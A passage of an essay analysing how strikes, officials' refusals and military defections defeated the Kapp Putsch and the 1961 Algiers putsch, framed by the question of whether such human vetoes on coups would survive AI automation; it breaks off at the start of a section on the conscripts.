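# Mass refusal and elite refusal in failed coups against democracies, and which would survive AI automation

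## What a coup needs from others, and who can refuse it

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by part of a state's own elite or armed forces to seize control of the government. Since the Second World War, plotters have overthrown the governments of 94 countries at least once (Zunes 2017, *Civil Resistance Against Coups*). Many other attempts failed, some after the plotters had taken the capital or the parliament. People the plotters were counting on refused to help: workers struck, clerks hid files, conscripts stayed in barracks, and generals kept their troops away. Scholars disagree about which of these refusals actually stop coups. Which ones do also affects how much protection a democracy would keep if AI systems took over the policing, soldiering and office work that plotters have so far needed people to do.

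### Coups, revolutions and self-coups

*A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "coup" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who used it in 1639 for the bold and lawless acts princes committed to preserve their own rule. After the French Revolution, writers also used it for attacks on rulers. During the Cold War, when soldiers were toppling governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America, many scholars applied it only to actions by the military. Most recent datasets include civilian actions again.

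Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which compares fourteen earlier definitions, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or civilians inside the state to unseat the chief executive. It can count as a coup attempt even if nobody dies. The requirement that plotters come from inside the state separates a coup from a revolution, in which masses of people with no position in the state bring the government down. Protests by thousands of students in South Korea in 1960 led President Syngman Rhee to resign, but Powell and Thyne don't count them as a coup because nobody within the government was trying to seize power. Coup plotters begin as a small, secret group rather than a crowd, so they need a great many other people to go along afterwards.

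In a self-coup, a sitting leader uses illegal means to escape limits on his power or to stay in office. Datasets usually separate these cases from other coups. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 of them from their list of candidates, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* also excludes "auto-coups".

Self-coups can still reasonably be treated as coups in a study of refusal, because they too depend on other people's cooperation. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, point out that a president who breaks the law cannot expect courts and legislatures to comply and may have no force of his own, so he needs accomplices, above all in the armed forces. They identify 31 self-coups since 1951. Two of the seven in presidential democracies succeeded, compared with 18 of 21 under dictatorships, and in their reading military backing distinguishes the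 successes from the failures, though seven cases is a small sample. According to an entry in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010), a leader already in office has an advantage over other plotters because people are less sure that the change is illegitimate and are harder for opponents to mobilise.

### Why holding the buildings is not yet control

Plotters usually begin by arresting the top of the government and occupying ministries, military and police headquarters, and communication and transport centres. They can do this in a few hours, but it is not enough. Sharp and Jenkins explain why in *The Anti-Coup*, using the example of a railway yard. Troops can occupy the yard, but they control transport only if the railway workers and managers are willing to run the trains as ordered. Similarly, plotters who hold a parliament building have gained no authority over its members.

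After the first seizure, the plotters must consolidate their power by getting the rest of the state and society to obey. This consolidation stage takes time even without resistance. They need judges and civil servants to apply their decrees, broadcasters to read out their announcements, police to make arrests and soldiers to fire on command. They also need legitimacy, meaning acceptance of their right to rule, and the endorsement of a monarch, a religious leader or a respected politician can help a good deal. They need much less from most of the population, who only have to stay confused or passive and carry on with their usual jobs.

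Sharp and Jenkins concede that the parts of the state not involved in a coup tend to capitulate readily, because the force against them looks overwhelming, they care little for the government, or they do not know what else to do. Successful coups are usually complete within forty-eight hours. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A refusal therefore has to take effect within days, before obedience to the new rulers becomes routine.

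### The human veto

The human veto is the power of a person or group to make a coup fail by refusing to take part. It has two kinds. In mass noncooperation, many people refuse, though none of them matters much alone. In elite defection, people whose orders others follow, such as commanders or a head of state, refuse to join the coup or withdraw from it.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 met both mass and elite refusal, although the Soviet Union was hardly an established democracy. Hard-line officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, sent armoured vehicles into Moscow and gave up after three days. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic within the Union, led the opposition from the Russian parliament building.

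Mass noncooperation covers labour, administrative and rank-and-file refusal. Labour refusal is a strike that withholds the work on which government and daily life depend. Yeltsin called for a general strike, but few people other than some miners joined. Administrative refusal is officials and bankers declining to carry out the plotters' orders or release money to them. Officials in Soviet state television let the evening news carry Yeltsin's speech. According to Sharp and Jenkins, the interior minister phoned the deputy chairman to warn him that he would be held responsible. Rank-and-file refusal is ordinary soldiers or police disobeying, stalling or staying in barracks. In Moscow, the crews of ten tanks turned their turrets away from the parliament and promised to help defend it. A general strike makes life hard for everyone, including the strikers, while refusal by officials and soldiers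 mainly affects the plotters.

Commanders and heads of state can refuse by abstaining, by actively opposing the coup, or by leaving after they have joined. The commander of the KGB's Alpha Group, an elite assault unit, abstained when he announced, hours before a planned attack on the parliament, that his men would not take part. Yeltsin actively opposed the coup and ordered army and KGB personnel in Russia to obey him instead. A better example of leaving after joining comes from Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city centre. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, recounts how their allies among the senior officers withdrew support once the attempt had stalled. Orbach judges that the decisive event was open opposition by the head of state, Emperor Hirohito, who ordered his generals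 to crush the revolt.

A commander who abstains from a coup denies his troops to the plotters, but he may be denying them to the government as well. In 1920 the German army declared itself neutral while the elected government fled Berlin. Some commanders abstain until they see which side will win. Their abstention hurts a coup if the plotters needed their help, but not if the plotters only needed them to stay out of the way. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), a study of soldiers whom authoritarian regimes order to suppress unrest, similarly divides their responses into exit (for instance, remaining in barracks), resistance (fighting for the challenger or staging a coup) and loyalty.

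Refusal within the military can be either mass or elite. A pilot who flies his own plane out of the plotters' reach counts as part of the mass, while a commander who orders the whole squadron away counts as elite because others follow him.

Scholars of coups often use "defection" in nearly the opposite sense, for officers who desert the government. A reviewer in Australian Outlook, for example, describes plotters bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has "defected" to the rebels. Elite defection as a form of the human veto means refusing to go along with the plotters.

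How much a refusal hinders the plotters depends on how easily they can replace those who refuse with other people or machines. They can replace one lorry driver but cannot quickly replace every lorry driver in the country, so mass noncooperation depends on numbers. A single monarch or respected commander may be irreplaceable, at least for the length of a coup.

### When a refusal is pivotal

Several refusals usually happen at once when a coup fails, and people later credit the one they admire or took part in. A refusal is pivotal if the coup would probably have succeeded without it. To earn the name it has to pass on three questions:

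1. Did the refusal come before the plotters gave up?
2. Did the plotters respond to it, for example by cancelling an operation, pulling back troops, opening talks or resigning?
3. Would the coup have failed without it?

We can answer the first two questions from dates and orders. The third is about something that never happened, so we can only judge how likely it was from what the plotters still had available and what they planned to do with it.

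The strike does not explain why the coup failed in Moscow, since most people ignored the call. The refusal of the Alpha Group's commander is a much better explanation. It came before the planned assault, which never took place, and the next morning the Soviet defence board voted to withdraw the troops. But the coup might have failed even without his refusal, because the head of the paratroops and the commander of the air force had refused too. Thousands of people also stood around the building, and the Alpha commander said he refused because he would not go against the people. Zunes credits the crowd with deterring the attack. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) Orbach was reviewing, credits Yeltsin's skill in convincing everyone, including the plotters, that their troops were deserting them.

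If either of two refusals would have been enough to stop a coup, the coup would still have failed without one of them, so only the pair together is pivotal. One refusal can also cause another. Suppose a general refuses to join a coup because he sees a crowd and will not fire on it, and the coup would have succeeded with his troops. Then he and the crowd are both pivotal, and it makes little sense to ask which of them "really" stopped the coup. A better question is whether he would have refused if there had been no crowd.

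### The three attempts

Three attempts against elected European governments supply most of the evidence.

In March 1920, Germany had been a republic for sixteen months. The Treaty of Versailles required it to cut its army to 100,000 men, and the government under the Social Democratic president Friedrich Ebert was disbanding the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of ex-soldiers. One of these units marched on Berlin instead of disbanding.

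In April 1961, France was in the seventh year of a war against Algerian nationalists. Nearly a million French settlers lived in Algeria, and about half a million soldiers, most of France's armed forces, were serving there. Officers in Algiers had helped bring Charles de Gaulle to power in 1958, and many felt betrayed when he prepared to negotiate an end to French rule.

In February 1981, Spain had been a democracy for only a few years. The dictator Francisco Franco had died in 1975, and his chosen successor as head of state, King Juan Carlos, had overseen the change to a democratic constitution. The prime minister had just resigned, Basque separatists were killing officers and police, and many senior commanders owed their careers to Franco.

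| Attempt | Date | Plotters | Aim | Length | Refusal usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, Germany | 13–17 March 1920 | Wolfgang Kapp, General Walther von Lüttwitz, Freikorps units | Replace the elected government with an authoritarian regime of "experts" | Five days | General strike; officials and the central bank |
| Algiers putsch, France | 21–26 April 1961 | Four generals, with parachute troops | Oust de Gaulle's government and keep Algeria French | Four days | Conscripts who would not follow the generals |
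| Spanish attempt | 23–24 February 1981 | Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, Generals Jaime Milans del Bosch and Alfonso Armada | Replace the elected cabinet with a government under military leadership | Under a day | The king and the regional commanders |

Sharp and Jenkins date the occupation of Berlin to 12 March, but the troops set out that night and entered the city early on the 13th. None of the three attempts lasted the seven days that Powell and Thyne require to count a coup as successful.

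The last column needs checking, partly because of who assigned the credit. Sharp and Jenkins present both 1920 and 1961 as victories of popular resistance, and their publisher, the Albert Einstein Institution, exists to promote nonviolent action. Zunes, who also writes for an organisation devoted to the subject, covers the Algiers putsch at length but leaves Spain out of his case studies, and he says that some of the attempts he omitted collapsed largely because elites opposed them. Singh, by contrast, treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He concludes that officers join the side they think will win and that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers. Orbach finds the theory useful but the evidence lopsided, because seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and his data begin in 1950,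 which excludes the Kapp Putsch of 1920.

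## The refusal of workers and officials in the Kapp Putsch of 1920

The usual account, that the general strike and the refusal of officials and the central bank defeated the Kapp Putsch, is mostly right. The order of events is important but less well known. Senior officials refused to cooperate with Kapp before the strike had taken hold, and Berlin's troops and police abandoned him only at the end.

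### The march on Berlin

On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the naval brigade of Captain Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, describes the brigade as about 5,000 openly anti-republican soldiers who wore swastikas on their helmets. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, refused to give it up. On 10 March he gave President Ebert an ultimatum to keep the brigade, hold early elections and put him in command of the army. Ebert and Noske refused, and the government suspended him the next day. Lüttwitz then told Ehrhardt to occupy Berlin. He brought in Kapp, an East Prussian official, only after that. Kapp's circle was not ready but agreed to take over the government on 13 March.

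The brigade set out at about ten in the evening on 12 March. During the night Noske asked the senior commanders to defend the government quarter. Arnold Brecht, a senior official who reached the Chancellery a little later, recalls in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966) that all but one of them advised against it, though other accounts give two exceptions. General Hans von Seeckt, who headed the general staff, gave the reason: "The German army does not shoot at the German army." Noske wanted to ambush the brigade in the Tiergarten park with one company and some machine guns, and was convinced that this would be enough. The cabinet chose instead to leave Berlin to avoid capture.

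Seeckt and his colleagues had not joined the coup, but that night Kapp only needed them to stand aside. *Social defence* (Martin, 1991), a text for advocates of nonviolent defence, argues that the population had to act because the army did nothing.

The ministers went first to Dresden. The regional commander there, General Märcker, would neither work with Kapp nor back Ebert unconditionally, and the ministers soon had reason to fear that he would detain them. They moved on to Stuttgart, where the troops had stayed loyal. Because they fled, Germany still had a lawful government that was free and that officials and soldiers could go on obeying, although the flight looked feeble.

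### Who called the strike

As the ministers left the Chancellery, the government's press chief, Ulrich Rauscher, gave Brecht a call for a general strike to pass to the newspapers. Rauscher had handwritten the names of the Social Democratic members of the government at the bottom. Ministers from the other parties did not sign. According to an article from the Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz (2020), an association for victims of Nazi military courts, the Social Democrats later tried to deny having called the strike. Brecht's account makes the denial hard to believe, but it does not show whether every minister listed had agreed to be named.

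The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College, dates Ebert's appeal to Sunday 14 March, but Brecht had the appeal before dawn on Saturday 13 March. The text quoted in the database demanded "the paralysis of all economic life" as the only way to save the republic.

The fleeing government could not organise a strike, so the unions did. The main union federation, under Carl Legien, and its white-collar counterpart backed the strike call on Saturday afternoon, according to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), a short history from the archive of the Friedrich Ebert Foundation. The Communist Party refused at first but joined on Sunday. The Christian unions followed on Monday and the civil servants' federation on Tuesday, by which time many of their members had already stopped work.

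Many of these people despised the government they were rescuing, which had used the Freikorps against left-wing uprisings a year before. Schneider explains that supporters of the Communists and of the Independent Social Democrats, a party to the left of Ebert's, wanted to stop the putsch even if that meant saving him. They also hoped the strike would win what the revolution of 1918 had not, including public ownership of key industries.

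### What stopped working, and how many people struck

At half past six on Saturday morning, Brecht telephoned his brother, told him that a putsch would begin in half an hour and a general strike would follow, and asked what he would do. His brother said he would fill the bathtub, because he knew from earlier strikes that the water supply might fail.

The strike took about two days to shut everything down. Many Berlin factories had closed by noon on Saturday, but trains still ran that night, and the cabinet took a scheduled one from Dresden. On Sunday troops occupied the offices of two pro-government newspapers, and within an hour all the printers in Berlin had walked out. The strike spread to the whole country on Monday. The unions exempted waterworks, hospitals and the administration of workers' sickness funds, but the water supply failed in much of Berlin.

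The accounts in the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Schneider and German History in Documents and Images, together with the diary of the artist Käthe Kollwitz, give roughly this picture of Berlin and the railways:

| Service | When it failed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Sunday 14 March | Leaflets, and news sheets in press agency windows; a special edition appeared on Thursday 18 March |
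| Trams, buses, underground | Sunday, the buses and underground by noon | Horse-drawn carts |
| Gas and electricity | Sunday evening | Emergency workers restored electric light in the western districts |
| Railways | From Monday | Almost nothing in the whole country |
| Post and telephone | From Monday | The telephone still worked on Sunday |
| Water | By Monday | Street pumps, which were running dry a week later |
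| Bread | Did not fail | Bakers were still baking on 22 March |

Kollwitz lived in a working-class district, and her diary, which German History in Documents and Images publishes in translation, describes the hardship the strike caused there. On 17 March she noted that the western districts had electric light, thanks to an emergency service of students and schoolchildren, while her own streets were jet black at night. On 22 March she recorded that the working-class districts had no light, coal, transport or fresh vegetables, and no water except from the pumps. Her husband, who cared for poor patients, was desperate about what the food shortage would do to the children. The strikers could hurt the plotters badly for a week or so, but their own neighbourhoods could not have lived like this for long.

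The number of strikers is uncertain. Schneider gives 12 million without saying where the figure comes from. *1920* (Riddell, 2021) and *When Workers’ Councils Defeated the Far-Right Coup in Germany* (Weipert and Balhorn, 2020) both open with the same number, and the introduction to Kollwitz's diary gives "more than 12 million" over three days. Weipert and Balhorn put all 12 million on strike on 13 March. That cannot be right, because Brecht saw Berliners hurrying to work that morning and the strike became national only the following Monday.

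The figure of 12 million strikers doesn't trace back to any count, and a count would have been difficult. Offices and factories had closed and the trams had stopped, so a clerk who could not get to work looked the same as one who refused to go. "Up to 12 million" is the more careful wording. The evidence that the strike was enormous is the shutdown of offices, factories and trams, not this number.

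### What the ministries and the Reichsbank refused

Kapp walked into the Chancellery at about seven on Saturday morning with two companions. One of them asked the state secretary, the senior official there, whether he was the former state secretary. He replied that he was the present one, advised them to take off their hats, and left through the garden. A little later a man came into Brecht's room with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, the head of Ebert's cabinet, and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and still gone on to work for Ebert. Brecht answered that the lawful chancellor of 1918 had told officials to work for Ebert, but nobody with authority had told them to work for Kapp.

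He left with the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat to keep them from Kapp. After the revolution, he had noticed how bare decrees looked without an official stamp.

This refusal came before any strike could have influenced it. The people Brecht met in the street had not heard of the coup. But he had read the strike call, so he knew he would probably not be resisting alone.

Among lower-ranking staff, the refusals were smaller, and some may simply have been absences. *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an excerpt from his *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*, recounts that Kapp's daughter arrived at the Chancellery on Saturday to draft the new regime's manifesto and found neither a typist nor a typewriter, so the manifesto missed the Sunday papers. That alone would have delayed it by a day, but the printers struck on Sunday, and Kapp had to address the nation through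 leaflets that soldiers handed out and aeroplanes dropped.

The new government also could not recruit the qualified people it needed. Kapp had promised a cabinet of experts, but several well-known conservatives declined to join, and some posts stayed empty. He appointed incompetent men to important jobs such as running the press bureau. Officials at the government grain bureau threatened to strike unless he stepped down.

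The most effective refusal denied Kapp money. He asked the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, for ten million marks. The bank's officers wanted an authorised signature, and every undersecretary in the ministries had refused to sign. When Kapp signed the request himself, the cashier rejected his signature as worthless. Schneider reports that the bank declined to pay out the rebel soldiers' wages. Kapp's government then ordered its representatives to take the money by force, and they answered that they would not become "official bank robbers". Kapp's troops held the city and could presumably have broken into the vaults, but his own men were unwilling to do it, and a robbery would have been a public admission that he did not lead a real government.

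The undersecretaries' refusal was close to elite defection, because they were few, whole ministries took orders from them, and the bank would not release money without their authority. The clerks and typists took part in mass refusal in the ordinary sense.

Many officials in the eastern provinces abandoned the elected government, and Prussia later removed 88 district administrators and six higher officials for their willingness to follow the plotters. Accounts of officials' motives in Berlin differ. Brecht credits most state secretaries with loyalty and reports that senior officials had considerable respect for the democratic ministers. Weimarer Republik's *March 1920*, a timeline that follows the historian Eberhard Kolb on this point, describes the ministries' strategy as "wait-and-see". Many senior officials had made their careers under the Kaiser and sympathised with the coup's aims.

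Brecht was one of the loyal officials and was writing more than forty years later, so he had reason to think well of his colleagues. But an official who refused visitors carrying hand grenades was not waiting to see who would win. Loyal officials and those who were waiting probably worked in the same buildings. In the first days the difference mattered little to Kapp, because neither kind would sign, but it would have mattered more if he had started to look like the winner.

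### How the plotters gave up

On Monday 15 March the strike became national. According to Schneider, Kapp first tried to end it by offering Legien places for union representatives in the new government. Legien refused, and Kapp then threatened strike leaders and pickets with death.

The same day, soldiers at the Chancellery fired on a crowd that had jostled them, killing several people, and Freikorps troops shot at strikers in other towns. The Global Nonviolent Action Database nevertheless says that Kapp and Lüttwitz were unwilling to use the army against the people of Berlin, and that most of the troops had by then lost faith in them. Both can be true if the plotters threatened more violence than they dared to order. Some members of Kapp's government wanted to negotiate with the workers' committees, while others wanted to shoot the union leaders and force people back to work at gunpoint.

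Politicians who had stayed in Berlin opened talks on Monday as well. Eugen Schiffer, the vice-chancellor, offered Kapp concessions to persuade him to go, while the ministers in Stuttgart all opposed negotiations. Representatives of the centre-right parties, supported by some Social Democrats, proposed new elections, a different cabinet and an amnesty if Kapp and Lüttwitz resigned. Kapp wanted a compromise in which both sides would condemn the strike, but Ebert would not consider it.

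On Tuesday a government aeroplane dropped leaflets over Berlin announcing the collapse of the dictatorship, and British officials let it be known that Britain would not recognise Kapp. That night a Berlin battalion mutinied, arrested its officers and declared its support for the constitutional government. On Wednesday morning the Berlin Security Police, which had accepted Kapp on Saturday, demanded that he resign, and news of another mutiny arrived. He wrote his resignation early that afternoon. Lüttwitz hoped to carry on as military dictator, but his commanders deserted him too.

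The brigade marched out of Berlin on Thursday. When onlookers booed at the Brandenburg Gate, the soldiers turned machine guns on them, killing twelve people and severely wounding thirty.

### What defeated Kapp

Most historians credit both the strike and the officials but disagree about which other causes to add. Erich Eyck, whom Sharp quotes, mainly credits those two. Brecht lists three causes of equal weight: the resistance of the workers, the loyalty of the state secretaries and "the shallowness of the whole venture". Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch* gives two other views. Richard Watt attributes the outcome to the strike and Kapp's total incompetence, while Chris Harman thinks the workers confronted the putsch with something far more threatening than a strike.

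The strike's timing and Kapp's response to it are strong evidence that it contributed to the coup's failure. The strike was national two days before Kapp resigned, and much of what he did in those two days was a response to it: the offer to Legien, the death-penalty decree, the use of emergency workers, and the demand that Ebert condemn the strike. The officials had refused to cooperate even earlier, and Kapp responded with makeshift appointments and the failed raid on the bank.

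It is harder to judge whether Kapp would have succeeded if only the workers or only the officials had refused. The provinces east of the Elbe offer a rough comparison, because the strike reached them but many officials there obeyed him. The historian Arthur Rosenberg, in *The Kapp Putsch and the Working Class*, judges that Kapp mainly had the upper hand in this region, though the strike caused his administration great difficulties. This suggests that the strike alone would not have brought him down in four days. But the army commands in the east had also accepted him and the big landowners supported him, so the comparison is far from exact.

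The reverse case, in which officials refuse and everyone else works, did not occur in any region. The Reichsbank's refusal would eventually have weakened Kapp, but Ehrhardt's men had marched because of their convictions and were unlikely to go home over a few days' missing pay. Kapp might have lasted weeks if the trains and electricity had kept running. Officials who were only waiting would then have seen a government establishing itself, and some would probably have started to cooperate.

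The plotters were weak in two ways. Few people supported them, but this is largely the same fact as the refusal, since a coup has a narrow base when those it counts on do not join. The leaders also wanted different things. Kapp aimed at a new constitutional order, whereas Lüttwitz wanted elections, a cabinet of experts and a larger army. They had put the operation together in two days. As Martin notes, Kapp swung between concessions and crackdowns, and neither won him any support. A more competent group might have prepared its own typists, bankers and ministers, so the disunity explains why these refusals worked so fast, but not why an entire country stopped.

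The talks in Berlin seem to have shaped Kapp's exit more than they caused it. They began on the day the strike became national, and the centre-right politicians who took part feared the strikers as a Bolshevik threat. Still, the offer gave the plotters concessions they could point to when they resigned. The special edition that Kollwitz read on 18 March announced new elections within two months and a reorganised government as a compromise between the old rulers and the new. On 10 March Lüttwitz had demanded early elections, and Germany did vote on 6 June.

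Berlin's soldiers and police were the last to abandon Kapp, within a day of his resignation, which makes their defection the immediate cause of the coup's failure. It was probably not independent of the strike. The police had accepted Kapp on Saturday and changed their minds after three days without light, newspapers or trains, perhaps because the strike had shown them that he was losing.

The army's inaction mattered more than its actions. By standing aside, it let Kapp into Berlin, but by Monday he needed troops throughout Germany to enforce his decrees, and the army was divided. According to Rosenberg, Kapp had no real support west of the Elbe or in the south, and the old government kept its authority in Württemberg, Baden, Hesse and the North Sea districts. In Rhineland-Westphalia, armed workers drove out the pro-Kapp Freikorps. Rosenberg believes the unfavourable reports from most of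 the country drove Kapp to despair. The extreme right seems to have drawn a similar lesson, as Weimarer Republik reports that it concluded further coups were futile as long as the army stayed neutral.

In Munich that same week, General Arnold von Möhl and his allies forced Bavaria's Social Democratic government out of office by demanding an emergency regime, even though crowds of strikers filled the square in front of the main station on 15 March. The Bavarian parliament then elected a right-wing successor, who kept his distance from Kapp and pledged loyalty to the constitution. Because Möhl left officials with a lawful government to serve, they had no reason to refuse.

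The strike was therefore probably pivotal, but only because the army was split and Kapp could not get the signatures he needed. The officials' refusal was probably pivotal too, in combination with the strike, which kept waverers from siding with Kapp. A united army behind Kapp might have overcome both. It could have shot pickets and broken up armed bands, as the army soon did in the Ruhr. The events of March 1920 cannot show whether it could also have got millions of people back to work.

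### What the strikers wanted next

The strike continued after Kapp resigned. On 18 March the union federations agreed to stay out until the conditions that had made the putsch possible were gone. In a nine-point programme, they demanded a purge of reactionaries from public administration, public ownership of key industries, the expropriation of large landowners and a decisive say in forming the new government. The Christian unions considered the demands political blackmail and dropped out.

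For a few days there was talk of a workers' government under Legien. Rosenberg considers it a real possibility that could have democratised the army and the administration, and blames the left wing of the Independent Social Democrats for refusing to take part. Schneider thinks it was never much more than a thought experiment, because the two socialist parties were too far apart and Legien did not want to be chancellor. The unions settled for a promise that the government would take account of their demands while respecting the rights of parliament. Most people went back to work on 23 March, and the government broke most of its promise.

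The unions did get rid of Noske. His successor gave command of the army to Seeckt, who had refused to use troops against the putsch. Only one plotter was ever sentenced, to five years of fortress detention, and amnesties in 1920 and 1925 covered most of the others.

In the Ruhr, the coal and steel region in the west, the resistance had turned into an uprising. Workers who had taken up arms against pro-Kapp troops formed a "Red Army" of some 50,000 to 80,000 and took control of towns including Dortmund and Essen. *Morgan Philips Price on Workers Councils and the Kapp Putsch*, a 1920 report from the region, found that most of them were in no sense Bolsheviks. A former staff officer told Price that the rising had begun only as a protest against the coup. By then some wanted a revolution, and others refused to hand in their rifles while the army that had stood by during the coup in March remained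 unchanged.

The government sent in that army and Freikorps units, including the Loewenfeld naval brigade, which Noske had ordered to disband on the same day as Ehrhardt's. By early April these forces had crushed the rising and killed more than a thousand of the rebels, while about 645 of their own men were dead or missing. France responded to the German troop movements by occupying Frankfurt until mid-May. In the June election the Social Democrats lost almost half their votes, and a coalition without them took office.

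## The refusal of conscripts in Algiers in 1961

The generals who seized Algiers in April 1961 had little to fear from a strike like the one that had paralysed Kapp's Berlin, because most of the city's European settlers supported them, and at first so did its police. They needed the army, and most of the ordinary soldiers in Algeria were conscripts who were doing two years or more of compulsory service and wanted to go home. Many conscripts did refuse, and they usually get the credit for defeating the putsch, but the evidence is patchier than popular accounts suggest. The generals were also short of support among senior officers before President de Gaulle told anyone to disobey them.

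### How the generals took Algiers

On 11 April de Gaulle told a press conference that decolonisation was French policy. The next day Maurice Challe, an air force general who had commanded the French forces in Algeria, agreed after long hesitation to lead a coup. Mitsuishi (2018), in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, reconstructs what followed day by day, relying mostly on the British historian Alistair Horne. Challe had eight days to prepare, and the plotters then postponed the start by a day.

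Late on Friday 21 April, the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment, 1,200 men of the Foreign Legion, drove towards Algiers from its base 30 kilometres away. General Fernand Gambiez, the commander-in-chief in Algeria, went out to see what was happening and tried to block the column with his official car. The paratroopers tipped the car into a ditch and arrested him. They also arrested Jean Morin, the government's chief representative, and a minister who was staying in the city. By three in the morning they held all the main public buildings.

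On Saturday General André Zeller announced on the radio that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara, and Challe made an appeal to the troops, which Grau (2016) quotes in *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists*. Challe said that he, Zeller and General Edmond Jouhaud, in touch with General Raoul Salan, were honouring the army's oath to keep Algeria, so that its dead would not have died for nothing. He asked his listeners whether they wanted Algiers to become a Soviet base. Grau traces this language to the army's defeat in Indochina in 1954, after which many officers saw every colonial revolt as part of a communist war on the West. In Algeria they had also promised the Muslims who sided with France that the army would never leave.

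These arguments were likely to move career officers. Conscripts had less reason to care, and the generals seem to have known this, because they also promised conscripts a shorter term of service. Brazzoduro, in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie*, mentions the offer but does not record that it won anyone over. Conscripts had reason to doubt it, since they could see that keeping Algeria French would take soldiers.

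A second force was supposed to take Paris. About 1,800 lightly armed paratroopers waited in the forest of Orléans and another 400 in the forest of Rambouillet, ready to join tanks and occupy the president's palace. The interior minister, Roger Frey, quickly caught their leader, General Jacques Faure, and several accomplices. After that, no orders reached the men in the woods, and they dispersed when a detachment of gendarmes, soldiers with police duties, told them to.

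The government was still in danger. Most of the army was in Algeria, and ministers were unsure they could rely on the two divisions in Germany or even on the gendarmes and riot police. The tanks they placed around the parliament on Sunday were Shermans from the Second World War, and some broke down. If Challe's paratroopers had landed in France that weekend, little could have stopped them.

### From Sunday to Wednesday

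On Sunday morning Challe counted the units that had joined him and found he could rely fully only on those in and around Algiers. Salan arrived from Madrid around midday. According to Horne, the former Spanish foreign minister who saw Salan off had told him the affair was lost, because the generals lacked spirit and had killed neither Morin nor Gambiez.

At eight that evening de Gaulle spoke on radio and television and forbade soldiers to obey the plotters. About three hours later his prime minister, Michel Debré, warned of an attack from the air. He told people to go to the airfields on foot or by car when the sirens sounded, and to persuade the arriving soldiers that they were making a mistake. Hundreds went and got vehicles ready to block the runways.

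On Monday 24 April Challe learned that so many transport aircraft had left Algeria that he could no longer invade France. Units that had promised him support began to withdraw it. The government cut off money and shipping to Algeria, and at five in the afternoon workers across France struck for an hour. That night General Jean Crépin declared that the French forces in Germany would stay loyal, and the next morning the government ordered them to Paris.

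By then Challe had concluded that he had lost, but he carried on until the end of Tuesday. The Algiers police went over to the government that evening. De Gaulle broadcast again and ordered loyal troops to fire on the rebels, but according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database none did. Around midnight the four generals came out on the balcony of the government building, found the microphone did not work, and went back in. On Wednesday morning Challe flew to Paris, where he was imprisoned, and the other three went into hiding. The rebels had killed at least three people.

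Algerians took almost no part in these events. The National Liberation Front (FLN), the movement fighting for independence, kept quiet and waited for the outcome. In *The Algiers Putsch*, Vaïsse (2021) treats the affair as a conflict among the French.

### The order that went past the officers

De Gaulle spoke in uniform for about six minutes. He told the French to use every possible means to block the plotters, and he forbade every Frenchman, "and first of all every soldier", to carry out any of their orders. He also assumed emergency powers under Article 16 of the constitution.

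Normally a conscript who disobeyed his captain risked a military court. After de Gaulle's order, a conscript whose captain had joined the putsch broke the law by obeying him. Horne believes that no French head of state had appealed to troops over the heads of mutinous superiors before. An anarchist editorial that La Presse Anarchiste (2013) has put online also gives de Gaulle's speech great weight. According to the editorial, the conscripts already opposed the putsch, and de Gaulle made their opposition legal.

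The order reached isolated posts because so many soldiers owned transistor radios. Older valve sets were heavy and fragile, and most stood in a kitchen or living room. Portable transistor sets went on sale in France in 1956, sold very fast from about 1959 and ran for up to six months on ordinary batteries. Brazzoduro describes how sergeants bought their own while privates often pooled their money and listened together, so each man knew his comrades had heard the same order. The army ran its own programme for the troops on Radio Algiers, but most conscripts preferred stations broadcasting from outside France. One of these, Radio Monte-Carlo, repeated de Gaulle's speech every hour. The plotters controlled Radio Algiers but never thought of jamming the broadcasts from France.

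A recording of the speech survives, so its wording and time are certain. There is also good evidence that soldiers were listening. Louis Mouillé, then a captain of gendarmes in the eastern city of Constantine, describes them following events on transistor radios even in the mountains. His memoir in *Alger ne répond plus !* (Mouillé 2016) lists the soldiers' anger at being stuck in Algeria among the reasons the generals failed. Nobody knows how many men heard the speech, or how many would have obeyed the generals if they had not heard it.

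The phrase "victory of the transistors" comes from Louis Terrenoire, de Gaulle's minister of information, who had an obvious interest in it. Brazzoduro calls it excessive but thinks it captures how new the radios were and how serious the danger was. Soldiers were already buying radios, and the army's own newspaper promoted them, which is enough to explain why the troops had them. Mitsuishi's claim that de Gaulle had thousands issued some weeks beforehand, so that he could speak to the troops when the time came, is almost certainly wrong. Mitsuishi takes it from Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal* and offers only a photograph in Horne's book as confirmation.

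### What the conscripts did

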